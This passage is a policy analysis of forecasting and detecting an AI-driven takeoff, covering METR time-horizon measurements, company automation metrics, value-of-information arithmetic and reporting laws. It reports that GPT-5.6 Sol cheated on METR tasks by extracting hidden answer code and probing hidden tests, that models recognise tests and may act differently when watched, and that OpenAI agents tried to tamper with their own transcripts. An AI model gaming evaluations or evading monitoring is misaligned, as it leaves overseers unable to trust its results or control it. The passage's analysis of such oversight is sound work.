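People who model the mechanism behind AI progress can reply that their models include the factors that would change its pace. In *AI 2027*, that factor is how much AI speeds up AI research, which people can measure before any takeoff. A modeller who predicts this quantity well deserves more trust about what comes next than someone who has only extrapolated a trend.

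Modellers have so far been bad at predicting how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, this was one of the worst, with progress at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, attributes the low figure mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had.

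Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new data and part from judgement. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo decided that a model would need an 80 per cent time horizon of only one year, instead of three, to automate coding. If the horizon doubles every four months, that decision alone makes the date about six months earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore turned to revenue and direct estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

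In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large a less than 4 per cent chance. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

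This result should lower confidence in the August model. Suppose someone had assigned 80 per cent probability to that model and 20 per cent to a faster one, under which such a speed-up had a 30 per cent chance. If METR's estimate is right, they should now assign the August model only about 35 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion about what it was.

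METR's estimate may be wrong, though. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Both findings could be true, since the companies may use AI differently. But if OpenAI's finding better represents the industry, the August model was not far off.

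The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. The modellers identified a quantity that outsiders can track, and they published probabilities that could prove badly wrong. But within about a year and a half, they went from overestimating the speed-up to underestimating it. Their record is a poor basis for telling a government in which year a takeoff will start.

### Forecasts of the takeoff in late 2026

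Since METR's report, several forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier. Most predict only when AI will reach certain milestones, so readers have to infer the speed of progress from the gap between them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | From full coding automation to superintelligence in about one year (Kokotajlo) or two (Lifland) |
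| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2050, if before 2100 |

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Its first milestone is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for this milestone. Extrapolating from the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028. This gap of more than a year comes mostly from the choice of method. The forecast also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software improvements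 alone can sustain the acceleration.

Paul Christiano, who argued for years that a takeoff would be gradual enough to notice, is now among the most alarmed. He has joined OpenAI's board but, speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Her third place in the AI Digest survey is a reason to take her view seriously, although predicting benchmarks in 2025 is a different skill from predicting a takeoff. She also told critics of the METR report that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

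Others expect rapid progress but doubt the most dramatic dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives slightly less than a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the most likely outcome. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would complete the feedback loop, but Clark's estimate doesn't cover how fast the loop would run.

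In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the method behind many of the early dates. He compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. His account is plausible because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. However, his evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, because Anthropic, where METR found the large speed-up, has not published data of the same quality.

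These disagreements should narrow soon. At least one company will have little use for human AI researchers by the end of 2027 if Lifland and colleagues are right. If Naam is right, people will still be doing much of the work then, and the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real tasks will have widened further. Outsiders will be able to tell who was right only if the companies publish how they do their research.

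## Detecting an acceleration once it has begun

A government would not need to know which forecast is right if it could recognise an acceleration soon after it began. To do so, it would need a measure that moves early, is hard to game, has a known margin of error and is visible to someone who can act. World output is hard to fake and its margin of error is roughly known, but it might not move until AI is already superintelligent. The share of a company's research done by AI could move much sooner, but the company defines and measures that share and decides whether anyone else sees it.

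### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and b is 0.86, the model completes 86 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 14 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon.

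The doubling time comes from a trend line fitted to the time horizons of many models, so it depends on the choice of starting year and tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) remeasured models on a larger set of tasks.

| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019 | New | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
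| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17-fold |

On the new tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the yearly growth almost five times as large. The trend from 2024 is probably a better guide to the near future, but it is based on fewer models.

Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a month, although mostly the same models were measured both times. It also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent, which equals two and a half months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR then corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Someone who compared a new model's horizon with an outdated figure for an older one could mistake a revision for an acceleration.

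### How long a faster pace would take to show

Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months and starts to double every two. After t months it has gone through t/2 doublings instead of t/4, so it is t/4 doublings above the old path. The gap is one doubling after four months and two after eight.

A gap of one doubling is within the error of a single measurement. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, but the 95 per cent interval extended about 1.2 doublings higher, to roughly eight hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, or about 1.1 doublings either way. If the old trend is known exactly and each new measurement could be off by 1.2 doublings, the delay in detecting an acceleration depends heavily on its size.

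| Doubling time falls from 4 months to | Gap reaches 1.2 doublings after | Growth in the horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.4 months | 28-fold |
| 2 months | 4.8 months | 5.3-fold |
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 3-fold |

More frequent testing helps only a little, because the gap is small in the early months. A tester who measured a new model every month could combine the results and detect the change from four months to two after about four months instead of 4.8, if the errors were independent. But the errors are not independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks.

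A lower threshold would shorten the delay in detecting an acceleration but cause more false alarms. With a 95 per cent interval, about one measurement in 40 will be above the interval by chance, so a tester who measured 20 models a year would raise a false alarm about once every two years.

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating rather than switch from one steady pace to another. In the standard model of the software loop, with the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, the pace rises tenfold in the 15 months after full automation. If the time horizon had been doubling every four months and kept step with software progress, it would be 1.2 doublings above the old trend after almost ten months. By then the pace would be 2.4 times its starting value, and about five months would remain before it reached ten times. The tester could give five months' warning only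 by measuring every new system and publishing the results immediately.

### The ceiling that METR reached in 2026

METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so one success or failure changes the result for the longest tasks by 20 percentage points.

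The next problem was cheating, which here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests METR used to score it.

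| How METR treats the cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the figure by the equivalent of a year and a half of progress. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

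METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This was a reasonable judgement about one model, but the same method can't be used to detect an acceleration, because testers who interpret an unclear result using the old trend are assuming that no acceleration has happened.

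Undetected cheating could cause the opposite error, because it would inflate a model's score and might lead testers to report an acceleration that had not occurred. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which makes it harder to compare model generations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them than in real work.

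Testers can partly solve this by using the 80 per cent horizon, which was only about three hours for Mythos Preview. If it is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, it will reach the same ceiling 2.3 doublings later. That gives testers about nine more months if the horizon doubles every four months, but less in an acceleration, when they would most need the extra time.

Longer tasks would make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but people would first have to be timed doing them. Timing three people on each of twenty month-long tasks would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five working years. Each further doubling of the horizon would double the hours needed. Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids this work by combining other organisations' benchmarks, but it does not measure research done inside a company.

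Another kind of horizon, which measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, is also close to its limit. It matters for safety because people who monitor AI often read that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median prediction, using data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the lowest estimate for Astra, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

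A detector should pick up this kind of departure from a trend. But the estimate is uncertain because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, and the improvement is greatest on puzzles and other problems that require many sequential steps. The improvement could reflect a change in how OpenAI trains its models rather than faster research. Several surprising models would be needed to show that the pace has changed, although one can be enough to show that a forecast was wrong.

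### Fourteen measures of automated research

A company can watch its own research directly instead of inferring the pace from finished models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for this. Five of them concern oversight, for example how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and how many defects people find in AI-written work. The other nine could help detect an acceleration. The first row of the table combines two of these nine.

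| Metric | What the company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Scores for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Short, tidy tests differ from real projects |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score | Better data or larger training runs may be the cause |
| Staff survey | Speed-up that researchers report for each kind of task | People misjudge it and may omit tasks they no longer do |
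| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI | A change in priorities also shifts the hours |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring may continue until AI can do the last tasks |
| Use of computing | Division of chips among research activities | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | It also rises when a company buys chips for larger models |
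| Permissions | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

Headcount shows why no single metric is enough. Replacing researchers with AI would eventually reduce headcount, but while people still do a few essential tasks, better AI makes each researcher more valuable. A company might therefore hire faster just before it no longer needs researchers at all, and layoffs would come too late to serve as a warning.

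The most promising measure for early detection is how much computing power a company assigns to its AI researchers. They need chips before they can produce anything, so this figure should change before results appear. It is also hard to fake for long, because chips used for research can't serve customers at the same time. The company could still relabel the work, since the same model can write code for products and experiments.

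More AI labour doesn't necessarily speed up progress, so compute efficiency is a useful check. Suppose the share of a company's chips running AI researchers rises tenfold and its staff spend most of their day checking the results. If compute efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, the company has automated much of its research but hit a bottleneck. If efficiency also starts improving faster, an acceleration is more likely. Changes in efficiency appear later than changes in AI labour, but they measure the pace of progress directly.

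Some of the metrics would reveal a company's plans or weaknesses, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals. Totals protect secrets but can hide a takeoff. If one of five equally large companies doubles its pace and the other four don't change, the total rises by only 20 per cent. An official who sees the five figures separately would notice the change much sooner.

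### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic has published more of this information than most companies. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's code had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, counting only lines of production code that company records can attribute to Claude. Company leaders' public estimates of 90 per cent or more also include scripts and experimental code. Under either definition, the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it could stay almost level throughout an intelligence explosion.

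Output per person has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The company acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 people in its research teams, staff reported a fourfold gain, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported a gain of 1.4-fold to twofold.

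Anthropic also repeats one test with every new model. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The fixed task makes models easy to compare, but Anthropic cautions that these speedups don't measure how much faster real training would become.

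A test of research judgement may be more useful as a warning, because people still choose most research directions. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model higher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

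With 129 cases, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way. The cases also favour the model, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. These results show some improvement in judgement, but not that Claude is better than Anthropic's researchers at directing a project.

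Anthropic's automation index measures the share of research and development that Claude leads under high-level supervision. It reached 26 per cent in August 2026, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. The index covers a wider range of work than code share, and is a better measure because it takes account of who directs the work. But it can rise without the original research getting any faster.

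Suppose a team does 100 units of work and Claude adds 35 units of tidying up that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude leads 26 per cent of the total, but the team does the original 100 units no faster than before. Something like this happened at Anthropic in April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They may have been valuable, but they did not replace four years of planned work.

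OpenAI's main claim, announced in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), is that it has reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A milestone of this kind is also a poor measure of acceleration, because it gives one date and doesn't show the pace of progress before or after it.

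The companies report all these figures themselves and have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate them. Reporting high automation impresses investors and recruits, but it may also attract regulation. Outsiders can't tell from the figures alone which motive is stronger.

The evidence on pace is much less dramatic than that on automation. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was higher, about a doubling, but its plausible range included much smaller speed-ups.

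These findings are compatible with rapid automation if work is now held up at a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human code review has become one, and that its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. If so, the automation figures show what could happen once the company removes the bottleneck, and the figures on pace show that it has not yet done so.

Even a company with full access to its own data would need some time to establish that its rate of progress had doubled. Suppose it can measure software efficiency to within 20 per cent, and efficiency normally doubles every four and a half months. Over three months, it would expect 0.67 doublings at the old pace and 1.33 at twice that pace. The measurement errors at the start and end of that period combine to about 0.37 doublings in either direction, so the two ranges overlap slightly. Over six months, the company would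 expect 1.33 or 2.67 doublings, and could easily tell which had occurred.

The companies also haven't decided how they would respond to a clear result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports several of these measures but has not proposed a level at which they would trigger limits on its research.

### What outsiders cannot see

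Public tests usually begin with a finished model, so they miss the period when a company uses a new system only internally. Anthropic's charts, for instance, have separate entries for Mythos Preview during its internal access period. Publishing can add further delay. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add the result to its public chart until 8 May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that limited capacity can delay measurements for some time after a release, and that METR skips some models entirely.

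In the earlier calculation, a tester with immediate access would detect an intelligence explosion when AI progress was about 2.4 times as fast as at the start, about five months before it became ten times as fast. If the company first used each system internally for three months and the tester took two more to publish, the public would not learn of the acceleration until progress was already about ten times as fast.

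Independent testers can get earlier access, but usually on the company's terms. OpenAI gave METR a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, shared the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about its own safety practices. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

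METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, because more serious misconduct would probably have come to light too. But if a later model misbehaves less, according to METR, testing before release cannot show whether the company fixed the problem or the model learned to avoid detection. A tester would need to examine the company's internal systems and how it trained the model. The same access would allow a tester to check how quickly research was progressing, which no public benchmark can measure.

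### The data that researchers want

Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could safely publish. Their three biggest unknowns are how quickly software efficiency grows inside the companies, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how much AI contributes to research. For the last one, they suggest reporting the share of technical advances that AI produces. This could be a better warning than the share of code that AI writes, because a thousand routine changes would count for less than one new training method. But companies would first have to agree on what counts as an advance and how to divide the credit when people and AI work together.

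| Quantity | What is public | What companies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Estimates from 3.5-fold to tenfold growth a year for the whole development process | Computing used to train each model since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total staff grew twofold to threefold a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Experiments | About 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs | Spending on each kind of experiment over time |
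| AI labour | Almost nothing | Spending on running AI for research |
| AI's contribution | Surveys and benchmarks | Results on real training problems and controlled trials |

The best evidence would come from experiments in which a company gave research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but these would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. The answers would be subjective but would at least show whether managers expect a shortage of chips to hold back a larger workforce.

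Some figures that companies already publish are hard to interpret without the missing spending shares. OpenAI, for example, announced the 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that runs its coding models, but did not give the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would mean quite different things.

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending. At both of the invented companies in the table, the number of people doubles in a year, computing for experiments triples and AI labour grows 100-fold. Software efficiency triples at both.

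| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on people | 33% | 20% |
| Spending on experiments | 66% | 50% |
| Spending on AI labour | 1% | 30% |
| Growth in total research effort | 2.7-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Implied returns to research effort (r) | 1.10 | 0.53 |

The calculation assumes fixed spending shares and steady efficiency growth, which would be only roughly true during such a rapid change. Even so, both companies could announce the same 100-fold increase in AI labour and the same improvement in software. After full automation, the loop would speed up at Company A and fade at Company B, if r stayed the same and nothing else interfered. An outsider would need the spending shares to tell the two companies apart.

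## What better knowledge of the speed would change about preparation

An outsider who could tell those two companies apart would benefit only if somebody then acted differently, and soon enough to matter. Decision theorists define the value of information as the amount by which it improves the expected result of a decision, so an accurate signal that changes no decision has no value.

Suppose a government puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 5 per cent. A protective measure costs 1 unit and saves 10 if the takeoff comes. Taking the measure now would save 0.5 units on average, which is less than it costs, so the government does better not to take it.

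Now suppose that a signal appears in 80 per cent of the cases where a takeoff is coming and, as a false alarm, in 10 per cent of the cases where it isn't. The chance of seeing the signal is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5 per cent.

A government that acts only when it sees the signal spends 0.135 on average and saves 0.4, so the signal is worth about 0.27. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.05 × (10 − 1) = 0.45, because the government would pay only when a takeoff was coming. Even an accurate signal is worth nothing if it arrives too late for the measure to help.

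The signal loses its value earlier than that. Once it appears, the chance of a takeoff is about 30 per cent. If the delay has already cut the possible saving from 10 to 3, acting saves 0.9 on average but costs 1, so the government should ignore the signal even though the measure would do some good.

The value also depends on what the government believed beforehand.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Best choice without a signal | Value of the signal | Value of perfect knowledge |
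|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 5% | Wait | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 10% | Either | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 20% | Prepare | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50% | Prepare | 0 | 0.50 |

The signal is worth most when the chance of a fast takeoff is put at 10 per cent, where preparing and waiting are equally good. At 50 per cent it is worthless, because the chance would still be 18 per cent if the signal did not appear, and the government would prepare anyway. People who think a fast takeoff is likely therefore have less use for the signal than people who are undecided about preparing, at least when the measure is this cheap.

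### Sorting measures by speed

As with the emergency plan, a measure is worth taking if the chance of a takeoff is greater than the measure's cost divided by what it would save in a takeoff. Here that ratio is 10 per cent. Measures that would save more than they cost even without a takeoff are worth taking whatever the forecast. Better medical countermeasures, for instance, also help against natural epidemics.

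The table sorts several measures that Chan and colleagues propose, with retraining added for contrast.

| Measure | Takeoff of ten years | Takeoff of less than a year | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical countermeasures | Useful | Useful if the factories already exist | Start now |
| Sharing reports of AI incidents between countries | Useful | Useful | Start now |
| Retraining workers | Useful | Too slow, so income support matters more | Depends on the speed |
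| An agreement to pace AI progress | Countries can negotiate as evidence comes in | Countries need it beforehand | Depends on the speed |
| Pausing particular research jobs in data centres | Rarely urgent | Urgent within days | Prepare now, start on a trigger |
| Emergency plan for loss of control | Useful | No time to write it | Prepare now, start on a trigger |

Better knowledge of the speed would help most with the two middle measures, retraining and income support. A finance ministry with a fixed budget can't fully fund both, and the right split depends on whether a takeoff lasts ten years or ten months. For the last two measures, it is more important for the ministry to know when a takeoff has begun than how long it will last.

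Anyone who designs a trigger must decide what to measure, who measures it, what action follows and when that action ends. Chan and colleagues leave open how much evidence each prepared measure requires. The rule above gives part of the answer, because more expensive measures need stronger evidence. A measure that costs 5 and saves 10 if a takeoff happens is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeoff is above 50 per cent. The signal in the example raises the chance from 5 to 30 per cent, which isn't enough. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise it to 77 per cent, which is enough to justify the measure.

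A government could therefore respond in steps. When a company sharply increases the computing it assigns to AI researchers, it would have to report monthly. If its software efficiency also began to improve faster, the government would activate the plan for pausing research jobs. Both figures would come from the same company's records, so they would not be fully independent, and the real chance after two signals would be lower than 77 per cent. It would help if the pause expired after a few weeks unless officials could show new evidence, because a false alarm would then delay research only briefly.

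### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues set three priorities. The first is visibility, which makes the other two easier. Besides standard reports on automation and pace, they want companies to disclose how they decide to give AI systems a wider role in research, where those systems influence high-stakes decisions, and what goes wrong. Governments would also pay for independent measurement. A stronger version would have outside evaluators test each system before the company uses it internally, or place auditors inside the company permanently.

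Permanent auditors have precedents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. An auditor inside an AI company would avoid most of the delay in public signals. But the auditor would have to understand research that changes every month, and the few people who can do that usually earn far more at the companies than they would as auditors.

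The second priority is to steer and constrain an explosion. One option is to make further development conditional on safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. Another is what the summary by Chan and colleagues calls a speed limit on capabilities growth. A speed limit is attractive because it has almost no downside if progress never speeds up. A government could set it at twice today's pace without needing to know whether a fast takeoff was coming.

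A limit on the pace of progress is hard to enforce because measurements lag behind the true pace. Under the central figures for the software loop, a regulator who measured the average pace over the previous six months would not detect that the limit had been broken until 11 months after full automation, when the true pace was almost three times its starting value. The regulator would then have about four months before the pace reached ten times its starting value, enough time to carry out a rehearsed plan but hardly enough to write one.

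Enforcement would need preparation too. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing data centres that run automated AI research more closely, and working out procedures with their operators for pausing particular jobs without interrupting other customers' work. They also suggest requiring some experiments to run on networks disconnected from the outside world. Governments could also steer automated research towards safety or neglected diseases by offering prizes, computing time or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it.

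Countries would also have to avoid fighting over the explosion. Chan and colleagues recommend war games, shared norms for reporting early-warning indicators, and research into ways to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. That research is one measure worth starting early, because two governments that wanted to slow down could not trust each other without a way to check.

Adaptation is the third priority. Governments would learn to use AI safely in their own work so they could respond faster, and would keep emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. Faster government could also be less accountable, so Chan and colleagues want AI systems in public service to follow the law, and want citizens and civil society to have AI tools good enough to detect and contest abuse. A slow takeoff would give courts and parliaments time to develop these safeguards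 case by case, but in a fast one officials might use the new systems for months before the first case reached a judge.

Anthropic (2026) raises many of the same problems in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, a research agenda for the group it set up to study AI's effects. On AI-driven research, the Institute asks how people can keep meaningful control over systems that improve themselves, and what measurements would show the overall speed of AI research and give early warning. It asks how a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion could really test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. It also asks where anyone could intervene to slow an explosion, and whether governments or companies should have that power.

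These questions were still open in May 2026 at a company that was already reporting rapid automation of its own research. A fire drill would be the quickest option to try. A company could give its board an invented set of indicators, reveal some of them late, and see whether the directors agreed on what to do before the simulated takeoff ended. The company would also learn which missing figure the directors asked for first, and could consider that figure a strong candidate for regular reporting.

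### What companies must report about internal research

Existing laws cover some of this, but legislators wrote them mainly for released products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must publish a report before or when they make a new model available to others, but using a model only inside the company doesn't trigger this requirement.

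The law does, however, require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. National Law Review reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries. The act also requires large developers to register, so officials will at least know which companies to watch.

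The European position is less clear. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that the EU AI Act could apply to internal systems, but not if a company develops and uses them only for scientific research. According to Kwon and Casper, using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for that exemption. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the act. The code asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they have to give regulators a detailed report only when they place the model on the market.

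| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summary of risk assessments every three months | General description of the company's safety process |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting applies even to models the company never releases |
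| Who decides that a model has changed enough to reassess or disclose it | The company | The company | The company |
| Share of research done by AI, or pace of progress | No specified indicator | No specified indicator | No specified indicator |

The last row matters most for anticipating a takeoff. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could honestly report that this risk was low without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed.

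Kwon and Casper identify further gaps. Both state laws require companies to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Regulators receive only summaries of the results and have no independent way to check them. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. If the company treated each change as minor, regulators could first learn that the system had become much more capable from the next quarterly summary.

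Even a complete quarterly report would suit a slow takeoff better than a fast one. If progress became ten times faster, the three months between reports would contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A rule that required monthly or weekly reports once progress sped up would address this without burdening companies before then.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether California's definition of a critical safety incident would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The definition covers four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack is not known to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with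 their own transcripts, but they did so during a test of hacking.

Since October, New York has moved from passing legislation to enforcing it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems independently. National Law Review reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Embarrassment may deter OpenAI more than the fine, since at the revenue rate reported in August the company takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes.

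A federal bill may close the gap in information about how fast AI is progressing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that the new version would leave stricter state laws in place, but that Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

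Democrats will control Congress from January, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus yet on what a law should contain, and President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are below the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

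### Do warnings lead to action?

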